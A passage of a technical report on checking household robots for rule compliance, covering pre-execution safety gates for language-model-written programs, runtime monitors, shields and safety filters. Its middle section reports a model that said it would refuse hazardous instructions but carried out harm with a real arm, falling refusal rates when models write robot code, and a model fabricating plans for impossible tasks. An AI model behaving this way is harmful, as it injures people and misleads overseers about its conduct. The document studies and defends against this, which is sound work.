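VeriPlan also has sliders that let users set how strictly the plan must follow each rule. This suits preferences, such as when to eat dinner, but for a regulatory rule the manufacturer would have to lock the slider at its strictest setting.

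### Programs that a language model writes

If the owner describes a behaviour in words and a language model writes the program, there may be no list of preconditions to compare. A checker can instead examine the owner's command, the plan or program that the model produces, or the robot's movements when the program runs in simulation.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that starts with the command. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and what is known or unknown about the user. The hazards it covers are physical injury, psychological harm (including invasion of privacy), tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template with conditions for preventing it. Fixed rules then determine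 whether the system authorises the command, rejects it or requests human input.

An authorised command comes with a contract. For the tap behaviour, the contract could require the bathroom to be empty before the robot enters. A planner writes the steps, and a program works through them in advance, checking the contract at each one. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects it. The check catches a plan that omits the look at the door. But the program follows the states the plan is expected to produce, so it would not by itself explore every moment when a resident might walk in.

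Obi and colleagues compared the decision stage with two language models that judged the commands directly, and with two earlier systems that check plans against formal constraints, SELP and RoboGuard:

| System | Safe commands authorised, of 83 | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Ambiguous commands on which it asked a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 91% |
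| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 72% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate has the best combination of results on commands with a clear answer. On ambiguous commands, where the correct response was to ask, it asked much less often than either language model. "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" is ambiguous if nobody has said what the bottle contains. Even if the 100 unsafe commands were a random sample of what owners ask for, zero errors on them would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The sample was not random, since the benchmark is synthetic and the same researchers wrote the first set of hazard templates. The evaluation scored decisions, crashes and completed tasks, but not how long an owner would have to wait.

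RoboGuard's error rate depends heavily on the test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent when attackers tried to manipulate the robot. In Obi and colleagues' comparison, it authorised 39 per cent of unsafe commands, and in their 30 simulated scenarios it let through 28. Many of those hazards came from missing information or from what would happen after the task, which its prepared rules did not cover. Before relying on a pre-execution check, a regulator should therefore test it on violations of the rule at issue.

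SafeGate takes its categories from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, but Obi and colleagues say they use the standard's general framework and do not load its full text. An authorised command has passed their hazard analysis but does not necessarily comply with the standard.

Some hazards only appear when the robot moves. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for a robot arm, then simulates the motion and runs five checks on it, for collisions, excessive speed, places where the arm could pinch someone, fast movements in the direction of the gripper's fingers, and use of too much space. Each check returns "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation. If the user presses "Fix", the language model receives the explanation and revises the program, which the user can then inspect and run again. In a study with 18 people,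 the group with these checks produced fewer safety violations than a group using the language model alone.

Kim and colleagues also tried putting the same rules into the language model's instructions and asking it to check its own work. Over three tasks, it stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts, with an average quality score of 6.3 out of 10. With the separate checks, the score rose to 7.7, but every task used all five permitted attempts, so the owner has to wait through more rounds. Three tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the higher score makes sense because a model that reads its own code does not measure how fast the arm will move.

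A behaviour that passes in simulation may still fail in the owner's kitchen. Li and colleagues describe a system, ReSkill, whose programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes and in 62 of 80 on the real robot. Those trials measured success at the task, and the gap between simulation and the real robot could be smaller or larger for compliance with a safety rule.

An exact check can also test the wrong thing. On Planetarium, a benchmark in the same survey, GPT-4o turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A program could read 96.1 per cent of the results and find a plan for 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a program that checks only whether a formula is well formed and solvable would still miss such errors. Asking the owner to confirm the formula in plain English helps when it expresses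 the owner's own wishes, but someone with legal knowledge should confirm the formula for the bathroom rule once, before any owner starts teaching.

Trusting the language model to refuse harmful instructions is not enough. Li and colleagues report that the refusal rate for harmful robot instructions across seven recent models fell from 73 per cent for ordinary text requests to 25 per cent when the models wrote robot programs. They also describe an experiment by Grover (2026) in which GPT-6 Astra declined all 15 hazardous instructions when asked beforehand whether it would carry them out. When it controlled a real arm directly, it refused none of the 15 and completed the harm in four. A separate component should therefore decide whether to accept a program. In another experiment in the survey, a small model produced fabricated plans for 21 of 22 tasks that had no valid answer, and an outside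 acceptance program rejected all 21.

### What to do about a conflict

When the Behaviour Checker finds a clash, TeachMe lets the owner delete a behaviour, amend it or ignore the warning. Ignoring it is reasonable if the owner taught both behaviours, since they may not care whether the robot goes to the kitchen or the sofa when the kettle is on. But if the new behaviour conflicts with a regulatory rule, the system should offer no "ignore" button and should keep the behaviour disabled until it passes the check, because the rule also protects other people, such as a visitor in the bath.

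Amending a behaviour is usually better than deleting it, since the owner had a reason for teaching it. A checker that has found the conflict can often suggest the change, which here is to add "and the bathroom is empty". The amended version needs a new check, because a change that removes one problem can create another. Li and colleagues describe a safeguard from a physics laboratory, where a command reaches the equipment only with an authorisation token tied to the command's exact contents. On a home robot, a similar token would become invalid if the owner or the learning software changed even one precondition after approval.

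If SafeGate lacks a fact, such as what is in the bottle, it asks the user, who probably knows. It also asks the user to create a template when it finds a hazard that no template covers. That is a lot to expect of an owner, who has no training in safety and may want the behaviour approved. For a regulatory rule, the manufacturer's staff or an independent assessor should write the template instead, which could take days. The robot can keep using its approved behaviours in the meantime.

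Fisher and colleagues leave any remaining conflict to the robot's principles layer, which they expect to balance building trust by doing what the owner wants against staying within the law. They consider trust crucial for robots that keep isolated people company, because nobody will use one they don't trust. Owners may switch off a robot that refuses every questionable request.

Regulators and designers can settle much of this tension before the robot has to reason about principles. Fisher and colleagues want designers to establish which rules are absolute, which are more important than others, and whether there are acceptable reasons to break them. They give the example of Germany, where, at the time they wrote, drivers could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that this would endanger someone else. If the regulator has said that the bathroom rule has an exception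 for a suspected fall, an engineer can write the exception into the property, and the checker can approve a behaviour that uses it. If the regulator allows no exceptions, the checker can reject the behaviour without weighing the owner's trust against the law. The principles layer would then only have to handle emergencies that neither the regulator nor the owner had foreseen.

It is unclear how owners would react to such a refusal, because the robot in Koay and colleagues' Robot House study never refused anyone. Warnings in that study did not lower the usability scores, but they concerned the robot's other behaviours, and people were free to ignore them. An owner who reads "I can't learn this because it could send me into the bathroom while someone is there" might accept the reason, especially if the next line offers a version that the robot can learn.

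## Monitoring for violations while the robot works

A behaviour that has passed its check can still break a rule while the robot works, because the model was incomplete, a sensor fails or the household changes. A runtime monitor is a program that observes the robot as it runs and reports when the robot violates a property. The robot loses working time only if the monitor raises an alarm.

### From a formula to a monitor

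A monitor reads events as they happen, such as "the robot is inside and the bathroom is occupied", and returns one of three verdicts after each. "Violated" means the run can no longer satisfy the property, and "satisfied" means the run can no longer break it. Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet known". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, showed how to generate such monitors automatically from formulas in linear temporal logic. They consider a plain yes or no misleading, because it would not distinguish a robot that has obeyed a rule so far from one that can no longer break it.

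The generator turns the formula into a state machine. It labels a state "violated" if nothing that could follow would satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if nothing that could follow would break it, and "not yet known" otherwise. It then merges states that it has no need to tell apart. For the no-entry rule, three states are enough if the robot starts outside:

- From "outside", the monitor moves to "inside" if the robot enters an empty bathroom, and to "violated" if it enters an occupied one.
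- From "inside", the monitor moves back to "outside" when the robot leaves. It ignores anyone who comes in later.
- The monitor never leaves "violated".

Suppose the robot goes in to mop an empty bathroom and somebody walks in after it. Monitors for three versions of the rule would return these verdicts:

| Time | Event | No entry | No presence | Leave within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot is in the hall and the bathroom is empty | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
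| 20 s | The robot enters | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 60 s | A person walks in | Not yet known | Violated | Not yet known |
| 65 s | The robot is still mopping | Not yet known | Violated | Not yet known |
| 72 s | The robot leaves | Not yet known | Violated | Violated |

The robot kept the no-entry rule throughout, but the verdict stays at "not yet known" because the robot could still break the rule later. To check the ten-second rule, a monitor needs a clock as well as states. The robot broke this rule at 70 seconds, and a monitor that acts only when an event arrives reports the violation two seconds late. Lanotte's method for revising rules has the same delay because it records each result at the first event after the deadline. A timer that produces an event every tenth of a second would cut the delay to at most a tenth of a second.

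Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that final verdicts are permanent. The no-presence monitor therefore has nothing more to report after 60 seconds, and someone has to restart it before it can catch the next intrusion.

### What a monitor can decide from a finite run

Whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict depends on the form of the property:

| Property | Example | Can the verdict be "violated"? | Can it be "satisfied"? |
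|---|---|---|---|
| Always p | The robot never enters an occupied bathroom | Yes | No |
| Eventually p | The robot finishes mopping at some point | No | Yes |
| p until q | The robot stays in its dock until the owner confirms the map | Yes | Yes |
| Always, if p, then eventually q | After every fall, the robot eventually raises the alarm | No | No |
| Always, if p, then q within a minute | After every fall, the robot raises the alarm within a minute | Yes | No |

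Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the run would produce a final verdict. The fall rule without a deadline is not monitorable, because no finite run can show a violation, and none can show compliance when another fall might always follow. The monitor would return "not yet known" forever. Such properties are common. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that monitors never reach a verdict on 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of typical specifications.

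Fischer proposes giving a provisional answer with a confidence score instead. The monitor counts how often the system has moved from each state to each other state, and builds the random process that was most likely to produce this run. The property holds in that process with a probability of either 0 or 1, which gives the answer. The confidence score compares how well this process explains the run with how well any process with the opposite answer could. If the system really is a fixed random process with finitely many states, and the monitor has a lower limit for the probability of any move, the answer eventually becomes correct and the confidence grows without limit. But a robot that keeps learning is not a fixed process, and its old counts may describe behaviour it no longer shows. A deadline is the simpler solution for a regulatory rule.

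A monitor also misses whatever its sensors miss, such as somebody behind the shower curtain when the robot enters. Bollig's notes cover this under diagnosis, the problem of determining whether an event that the observer cannot see always leaves some later trace. If the bather walks out past the robot a few minutes later, the monitor can infer that the room was occupied when the robot went in. That helps whoever has to correct the behaviour, but it comes too late to prevent the intrusion. If the bather leaves unseen through another door, no monitor can detect the violation, because the recording is the same as that of a lawful visit.

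### One run instead of all runs

A monitor takes little computation because it follows only the current run, whereas a model checker had to search 130,593 states for the Care-O-bot. The monitor for the no-entry rule has three states, however large the house is, and uses only its current state and the next event. When Bauer and colleagues generated monitors from a collection of practical specifications, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions. Generating a monitor can take longer, but it is done only once.

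A monitor doesn't need a model of the robot. It can check the behaviour of a policy with billions of parameters, far too large for current verifiers, as long as another component reliably turns camera images into statements such as "occupied".

Like a test, the monitor provides no information about situations the robot has not met. It also reports a breach of the no-entry rule only once the robot is in the room with the bather. The report can make the robot leave and lead the manufacturer to disable the behaviour, but it does not prevent the first intrusion.

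### The time budget

To prevent harm, the robot must finish sensing, checking and stopping before the harm occurs. A robot moving at speed v covers this distance in the meantime:

distance = v × (sensing time + checking time) + v² / 2b

At 1 metre per second, a robot travels 0.1 metres during a check that takes 100 milliseconds. It travels another 0.05 metres if the camera needs 50 milliseconds to deliver an image, and 0.5 metres while stopping if its braking rate, b, is 1 metre per second squared. The total is 0.65 metres, so a robot closer than that to the bathroom when the monitor's sensors pick up a bather will cross the threshold. If the monitor takes a reading only every 100 milliseconds, the robot can travel up to another 0.1 metres before the sensors pick up someone who appears just after a reading.

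An instant check would shorten the robot's 0.65-metre stopping distance by only 0.1 metres. Halving the robot's speed would reduce it to 0.2 metres, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. Slowing down near a bathroom door therefore shortens the stop much more than a faster processor would.

The monitor can use the same figure to give a warning in time. It checks a stricter rule in place of the original, requiring the bathroom to be empty whenever the robot is within 0.65 metres of the threshold and moving towards it. A violation of the stricter rule leaves the robot just enough room to stop, plus any margin the engineer adds.

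### Measured delays in the Robot Operating System

Most measurements of monitoring delays come from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform in which a robot's components exchange messages. The tool ROSMonitoring generates monitors that intercept these messages. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), a robot took almost the same time to complete an inspection task with monitors as without them, averaged over 30 runs. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), the monitoring delay for a simulated rover stayed almost constant as the number of points to inspect grew. The monitors in both cases only observed the messages.

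Delays are larger when a component has to wait for the monitor's verdict. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, monitored long-running operations such as driving to a room, which ROS calls actions. They simulated a wheeled robot with an arm. Separate programs controlled the driving and the arm independently, and neither program had enough information to determine whether the two movements were safe together. One rule prohibited opening the gripper while the robot was driving. Without the monitor, the robot obeyed a request to open its gripper and dropped the box it was carrying. The monitor rejected the request, and the robot drove on with the box.

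To measure the delay from monitoring, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used actions that only computed short sequences of numbers. In the simplest arrangement, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action, rising to a median of nearly 17 when actions returned the most data. The median slowdown was 6.5 times only because the actions were so short. A 20-second trip to the bathroom would take about a tenth of a per cent longer. However, the monitor in this benchmark approved everything without checking any rules, and the robot's software ran one action at a time. Real rules would take longer to check, and simultaneous actions would have to wait their turn.

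Messages that arrive in the wrong order can cause a worse problem. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, monitored the battery software of a firefighting drone, in which one component publishes the charge and another a status such as "critical". The status often reached the monitor before the reading that justified it, so the monitor reported violations that had not happened. The researchers then held messages back until one had arrived on every channel, and released them in the order they were sent. This stopped the false reports but caused long delays, because one channel was silent until the charge fell to 40 per cent. By then about 60 readings had gone out at 25 a second, so the earliest had waited more than two seconds. A home robot moving at 1 metre per second would have travelled over two metres in that time.

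None of these studies measured delays on a robot working in a home, where the processor also has to run cameras and neural networks. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) advises teams to decide how much overhead they can accept before choosing a way of checking.

### Predicting a violation

A predictive monitor forecasts the next few seconds and evaluates the property on that forecast. For the robot's own movement, a simple physical model may be enough. If the robot is 0.3 metres from a forbidden area and needs 0.5 metres to stop, it can no longer avoid a violation, and the monitor can return "violated" before the robot enters the area. People are harder to predict, so a forecast of where someone will walk needs a margin for error.

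*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes conformal prediction as a way to set that safety margin. An engineer tests the predictor on recorded runs with known outcomes, measures its error on each, and sets the margin to an error it seldom exceeded. Suppose the predictor expects the robot to stay 0.3 metres farther from a person than the rule requires. If it overestimated this distance by at most 0.2 metres in 95 per cent of the recorded runs, the robot can continue with 0.1 metres to spare. If the figure was 0.35 metres, the monitor raises an alarm, although the robot would probably have complied. A poor predictor therefore causes false alarms more than missed violations, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones.

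The 95 per cent is also an average over all runs, so it can hide frequent errors in rare situations, as the overall success rate did in Lanotte's hospital simulation. An engineer who cares about encounters with people should calibrate the predictor on those encounters alone.

### Monitors for learned components

Wear on the robot or a new environment can make a network trained as a barrier function unreliable, even if it was sound at first. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test during operation whether the network still fits the robot. In their version, the function gives each state a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If this number does not rise on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no higher than the starting value, for example at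 most 2 per cent if the robot starts at 0.02.

The monitor cannot observe an average, only single rises and falls, so it keeps a score that works like a series of bets against the claim that the number does not rise on average. The score starts at 1, and at each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in the barrier value)

where λ is the stake, which the monitor sets from earlier changes. If the claim is true, no way of choosing the stakes makes the score grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm limit α of 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20. If the barrier value rises by a tenth of itself at every step and the monitor bets the maximum allowed, the score grows by a factor of 1.1 each time and passes 20 after 32 steps.

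The limit is "anytime-valid", meaning that it covers the whole run even though the monitor checks the score after every step. An ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent error rate would produce more and more false alarms if repeated at each step. But the guarantee limits alarms only when the barrier function is sound. It does not limit missed dangers, and Cao and colleagues state that their monitor does not predict unsafe events directly.

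In simulations with sound barrier functions, the standard version of the monitor stayed well within its 5 per cent limit. From the worst of 1,000 starting states, it raised a false alarm in 0.9 per cent of runs. The researchers also tried the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, as it controlled a robot arm that opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced faults such as reversing the direction of its movements or pushing its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. Without a stop, this happened in 83 of 180 faulty runs. They then made the arm stop at each alarm, with three versions of the alarm threshold:

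| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs, of 180 | Share of the 83 exits not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower at the start of the run | 27% | 19 | 23% |
| Constant | 10% | 40 | 48% |
| Higher at the start of the run | 10% | 65 | 78% |

The best result therefore depends on a much weaker guarantee than the 10 per cent the researchers set for the monitor. The monitor missed many of the remaining exits because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The monitor needed only 0.43 milliseconds per step, so computing speed was not the obstacle.

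The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. At its most sensitive threshold, it stopped 137 of the 180 faulty runs and kept the arm from leaving the workspace in 64 of them. In most of the other 73, the arm would have stayed inside anyway. These unnecessary stops prevented few completed tasks, because the faults were so severe that the arm finished its task in only 12 runs without the stop and 10 with it. Unnecessary stops would interrupt more useful work if the faults were mild enough for the robot to keep working.

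Other monitors use a neural network to assess the task itself, for example by estimating the robot's progress from camera images. Wan and colleagues compare such verifiers by availability, meaning how early, how often and with how few resources they can produce a result, and credibility, meaning how much a good score reveals about the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises. A person watching the robot can judge it most directly but can't watch all day. A learned verifier can score every moment, but its scores are reliable only in situations similar to its training data. Signals that the policy already computes, such as its own uncertainty, need almost no extra computation, but they measure the policy and not the room. The uncertainty could be very low even as the robot drives into an occupied bathroom.

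Some systems use learned verifiers to decide when to call for help. In Sirius-Fleet (Wan et al.), networks that predict future camera images give early warning of failures across a fleet of robots, and the alarm thresholds relax as the policies improve. ThriftyDAgger hands control to a person when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, but only within a set limit on interventions. This limit suits a factory with an operator on duty better than a home, where the person who has to respond may be asleep or in the bath.

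Before relying on a learned verifier, a regulator should ask for its miss and false-alarm rates on runs that people have labelled for compliance with the relevant rule, not just for task success.

### When false alarms stop the robot

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the robot would break the bathroom rule on one visit in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of violations but raises an alarm on 2 per cent of lawful visits. Over 1,000 visits, the monitor will raise about 20 false alarms and one genuine one. If each alarm halts the robot until somebody restarts it, nearly all the downtime the monitor causes will be unnecessary, and the owner may start dismissing alarms without looking.

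The number of checks matters as much as the error rate. A learned verifier that gives a verdict every second and is wrong once in 1,000 verdicts would stop a compliant robot three or four times an hour. Cao and colleagues' guarantee avoids this within a run, but their monitor resets with each run. With a 5 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm per run and 20 runs a day, it could still cause an average of one false alarm a day.

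Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the runs. Spreading 5 per cent over 20 runs leaves 0.25 per cent for each and raises the score that triggers the alarm from 20 to 400. In the example where the score grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, the alarm would then come after 63 steps instead of 32. A barrier value that started at 0.02 would pass 1 after 42 steps, so the robot could be in an unsafe state before the alarm.

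The alarm threshold can be more sensitive when the robot's response to an alarm takes less time. If an alarm at the bathroom door only makes the robot wait two seconds and look again, 20 false alarms add 40 seconds. This works when waiting is safe, as it is in the hall. A robot that is helping someone out of a chair can't simply pause, so for that task the manufacturer has to reduce the error rate instead.

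## Blocking unsafe actions while the robot works

A component between the policy and the motors checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. It can therefore keep the robot out of an occupied bathroom, which a monitor that only reports cannot do. The robot could then use a new behaviour before anyone has assessed it. The component may look up safe actions in a table prepared beforehand, limit the robot's speed near a hazard, or allow a movement only if the robot can still stop safely afterwards.

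### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, added shields to systems that learn by trial and error. Before the robot starts work, a program computes the shield from a formal rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The program treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, in which people and objects may make any move the model allows, including the worst one for the robot.

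*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program computes a shield. The program starts with the states that break the rule, then repeatedly adds every state from which the surroundings can force a violation whatever the robot does, until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the robot has at least one action that is certain to keep it within these safe states. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

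Suppose the robot must leave the bathroom within ten seconds if somebody comes in. Since somebody could arrive at any moment, positions more than ten seconds from the door are dangerous even when the room is empty, so the shield keeps the robot within ten seconds of the door. Four seconds after a person arrives, any position more than six seconds from the door is dangerous. If the robot is six seconds from the door when someone walks in, it may therefore go on mopping there for four seconds and must then leave.

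If a person can also block the doorway in the model, every position inside is dangerous and the shield never lets the robot in. This worst-case approach gives an absolute guarantee within the model, but it can rule out useful work because of something that hardly ever happens.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the policy chooses. Replacement is easier to add to an existing robot because the policy needs no changes. In both cases, the proof does not depend on how the policy works. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the rule and the simplified model, so a policy with billions of parameters needs no larger shield than a short if-then policy.

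The model can still become too large, although Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle models with billions of states. Engineers can shrink it by leaving out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the robot's destination. The finished table also has to fit into the robot's memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that computes shields, can compress them for small on-board computers.

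If no action is completely safe, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. It usually considers only a limited number of steps, because small risks add up. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of intruding on each visit has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 visits.

A shield can also apply a risk threshold at every step and still let the total risk exceed it. In an example from the same review, one action has a 10 per cent chance of causing a violation, another has none, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. A shield might allow the risky action because the robot could stay within the limit by acting safely afterwards. But if the shield applies the same reasoning at every step, the robot can take the risky action four times, with a total risk of 34 per cent. A regulator who sets a risk limit should therefore specify whether it applies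 to each action, each visit or each year.

### Online shielding

A household changes too often for a robot to rely on a table that takes hours to compute. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) analyse only the situations that could arise soon. Their example is a service robot in a corridor, which doesn't have to choose its next route until it reaches the end. While it drives, a program works out where everyone else could be by then and calculates the risk of each route.

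The test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake has to avoid hitting the other. Looking up to 17 steps beyond the next decision always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and near 30 steps the average was over ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. By comparison, an offline shield that looked ten steps ahead in a similar game had taken about six hours to compute on an ordinary notebook computer.

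If the robot needs 20 seconds to reach the bathroom, a three-second analysis will be ready in time. But the method has no upper limit on computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the robot can wait if necessary. Their shield never blocks the safest available action, even if that action is risky. This prevents the robot from getting stuck, but to enforce a regulatory rule, the engineer has to make sure at least one of the options, such as waiting in the hall, is safe.

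Allowing for sensor errors takes more time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several methods of doing so. On a model of an aircraft steering along a taxiway, a shield that kept one running estimate of the aircraft's state took 9.4 microseconds per check. A sampling method took 21.2 milliseconds, and a more thorough calculation took 83.1 milliseconds. The thorough calculation would be too slow for a robot that receives 30 commands a second, even on the server processor used for these measurements. On a larger model, the sampling method took 383.9 milliseconds and the thorough calculation was not feasible.

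### Control barrier functions

Shields of this kind choose among separate actions, such as "enter" and "wait". Speed and direction vary continuously, and for these engineers often use a safety filter based on a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit (the barrier functions used to check a policy offline have the opposite sign). The filter enforces the condition

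rate of change of h + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, h is the distance minus 0.5. For a person standing still, the rate of change of h is minus the robot's approach speed, so with γ at 1 per second the condition becomes

approach speed ≤ distance − 0.5

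with distance in metres and speed in metres per second:

| Distance from the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s |

A robot that starts at 1.5 metres and always approaches as fast as the filter allows will be at 0.87 metres after one second and 0.55 metres after three, and will never reach 0.5 metres.

At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. For example, if a person is 0.8 metres away and the policy proposes moving towards them at 0.8 metres per second and sideways at 0.4, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot may then pass the person and still reach its destination.

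The constant γ has to suit the robot's brakes. With γ at 1, a robot that slows from 1 metre per second as late as allowed has to brake at 1 metre per second squared. With γ at 10, it could keep up that speed until it was 10 centimetres from the limit, but would then have to brake ten times as hard.

People also move. If a person one metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the gap is allowed to close at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so the robot must back away at 0.5 metres per second or faster. If a wall is behind the robot, it has no permitted command left. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "realizability" for the requirement that a safe action exists in every state, and describes a way to verify this before the robot starts work.

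For the bathroom rule, h could be the robot's distance from the threshold while somebody is inside. But if a person comes in through a second door when the robot is 0.2 metres from the threshold and moving at 1 metre per second, the speed limit drops to 0.2 metres per second and the robot can't brake in time. To avoid this, the robot would have to approach even an empty bathroom slowly enough to stop at the threshold.

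### Verified stopping

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich makes sure that the robot always has a safe way to stop. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied this to a robot arm at a table where a person is working. The learned policy proposes a goal for the arm, perhaps five times a second. A separate program runs much faster, for example 250 times a second, and repeats the following steps:

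1. It plans one short step towards the goal, followed by a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this movement and all the space that the person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two never overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the program verified in the previous cycle.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if it can stop safely afterwards, so it always has a verified stop available, whatever the policy proposes. The verification assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a value from a safety standard, and that a motion-tracking system or similar device locates the person's joints within a known error. The person can still walk into the arm once it has stopped, so the method guarantees only that the arm will not be moving when they touch.

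The same calculation for a wheeled home robot shows why the frequency of the program's checks matters. At 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second squared, the robot takes one second and half a metre to stop. A person could come two metres closer in that time, so the robot needs a gap of at least 2.5 metres. Checking every 4 milliseconds adds about a centimetre to the gap, while checking five times a second adds 60 centimetres. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot could work with a gap of just over half a metre.

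Thumm and Althoff tested the arm in simulation with recorded human movements. The policy learned better with the check, because collisions no longer cut its attempts short. They describe an earlier safety layer for motorway driving that removed every unsafe manoeuvre from the policy's options. This layer prevented all collisions and sped up learning, but the policy could only choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method for arms to other robots, including mobile ones, as long as they can always reach a safe state such as a standstill.

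Stopping before every possible contact makes close cooperation difficult. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that lets a robot arm keep moving if any contact would be too weak to injure the person. The program determines whether the arm could trap a part of the body or only push it away, since people can safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher if they are free to move. It then limits the arm's energy according to the type of contact and the part of the body. In experiments, the arm worked considerably faster than with earlier methods and stayed below the injury limits.

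Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot arm beside a person, but a robot that stops inside an occupied bathroom breaks the ten-second rule. That robot's verified manoeuvre would have to be driving out, and the program would have to prove that the way out stays clear.

### Safety layers for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are too large for current verifiers, so a separate safety layer is attractive. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called AEGIS. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object the arm is most likely to hit. Other programs locate this object with depth cameras and enclose it in an ellipsoid, and a control barrier function keeps the arm's hand outside the ellipsoid.

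The researchers placed extra obstacles in 16 simulated tasks and ran 1,600 episodes with the model π0.5, with and without the layer. The task groups have the names of the benchmark's suites, and "Long" contains the longest tasks:

| Task group | Episodes without a collision: π0.5 alone, with AEGIS | Tasks completed: π0.5 alone, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0%, 68.0% | 59.3%, 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0%, 76.5% | 60.0%, 82.8% |
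| Object | 18.0%, 71.3% | 57.5%, 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5%, 59.8% | 54.3%, 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |

On average, the layer made the robot more successful as well as safer, because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. However, the robot completed fewer long tasks with the layer than without it. Hu and colleagues observed that the layer can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model behaves erratically and may not recover.

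AEGIS has a proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31 per cent of episodes. The proof assumes that the layer has identified the right object and enclosed all of it, but the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, and the program that cleaned up the depth data sometimes cut off part of the right one. The proof also covers only the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) deals with other parts of the arm and with moving hazards.

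The filter added 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2 per cent of the control cycle. This seems to exclude the time the vision-language model takes to name the obstacle, since the whole cycle lasted only about 19 milliseconds. If the scene changes, the model has to run again, which takes much longer. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that adds 49.3 milliseconds per step. The safety calculation takes 11.4 milliseconds, and most of the rest goes on finding objects and working out which one the robot is supposed to touch. At 20 commands a second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds. The policy needs about 30 of those, so the robot can keep up only if the filter and the policy run at the same time. The filter sharply reduced collisions with stationary obstacles.

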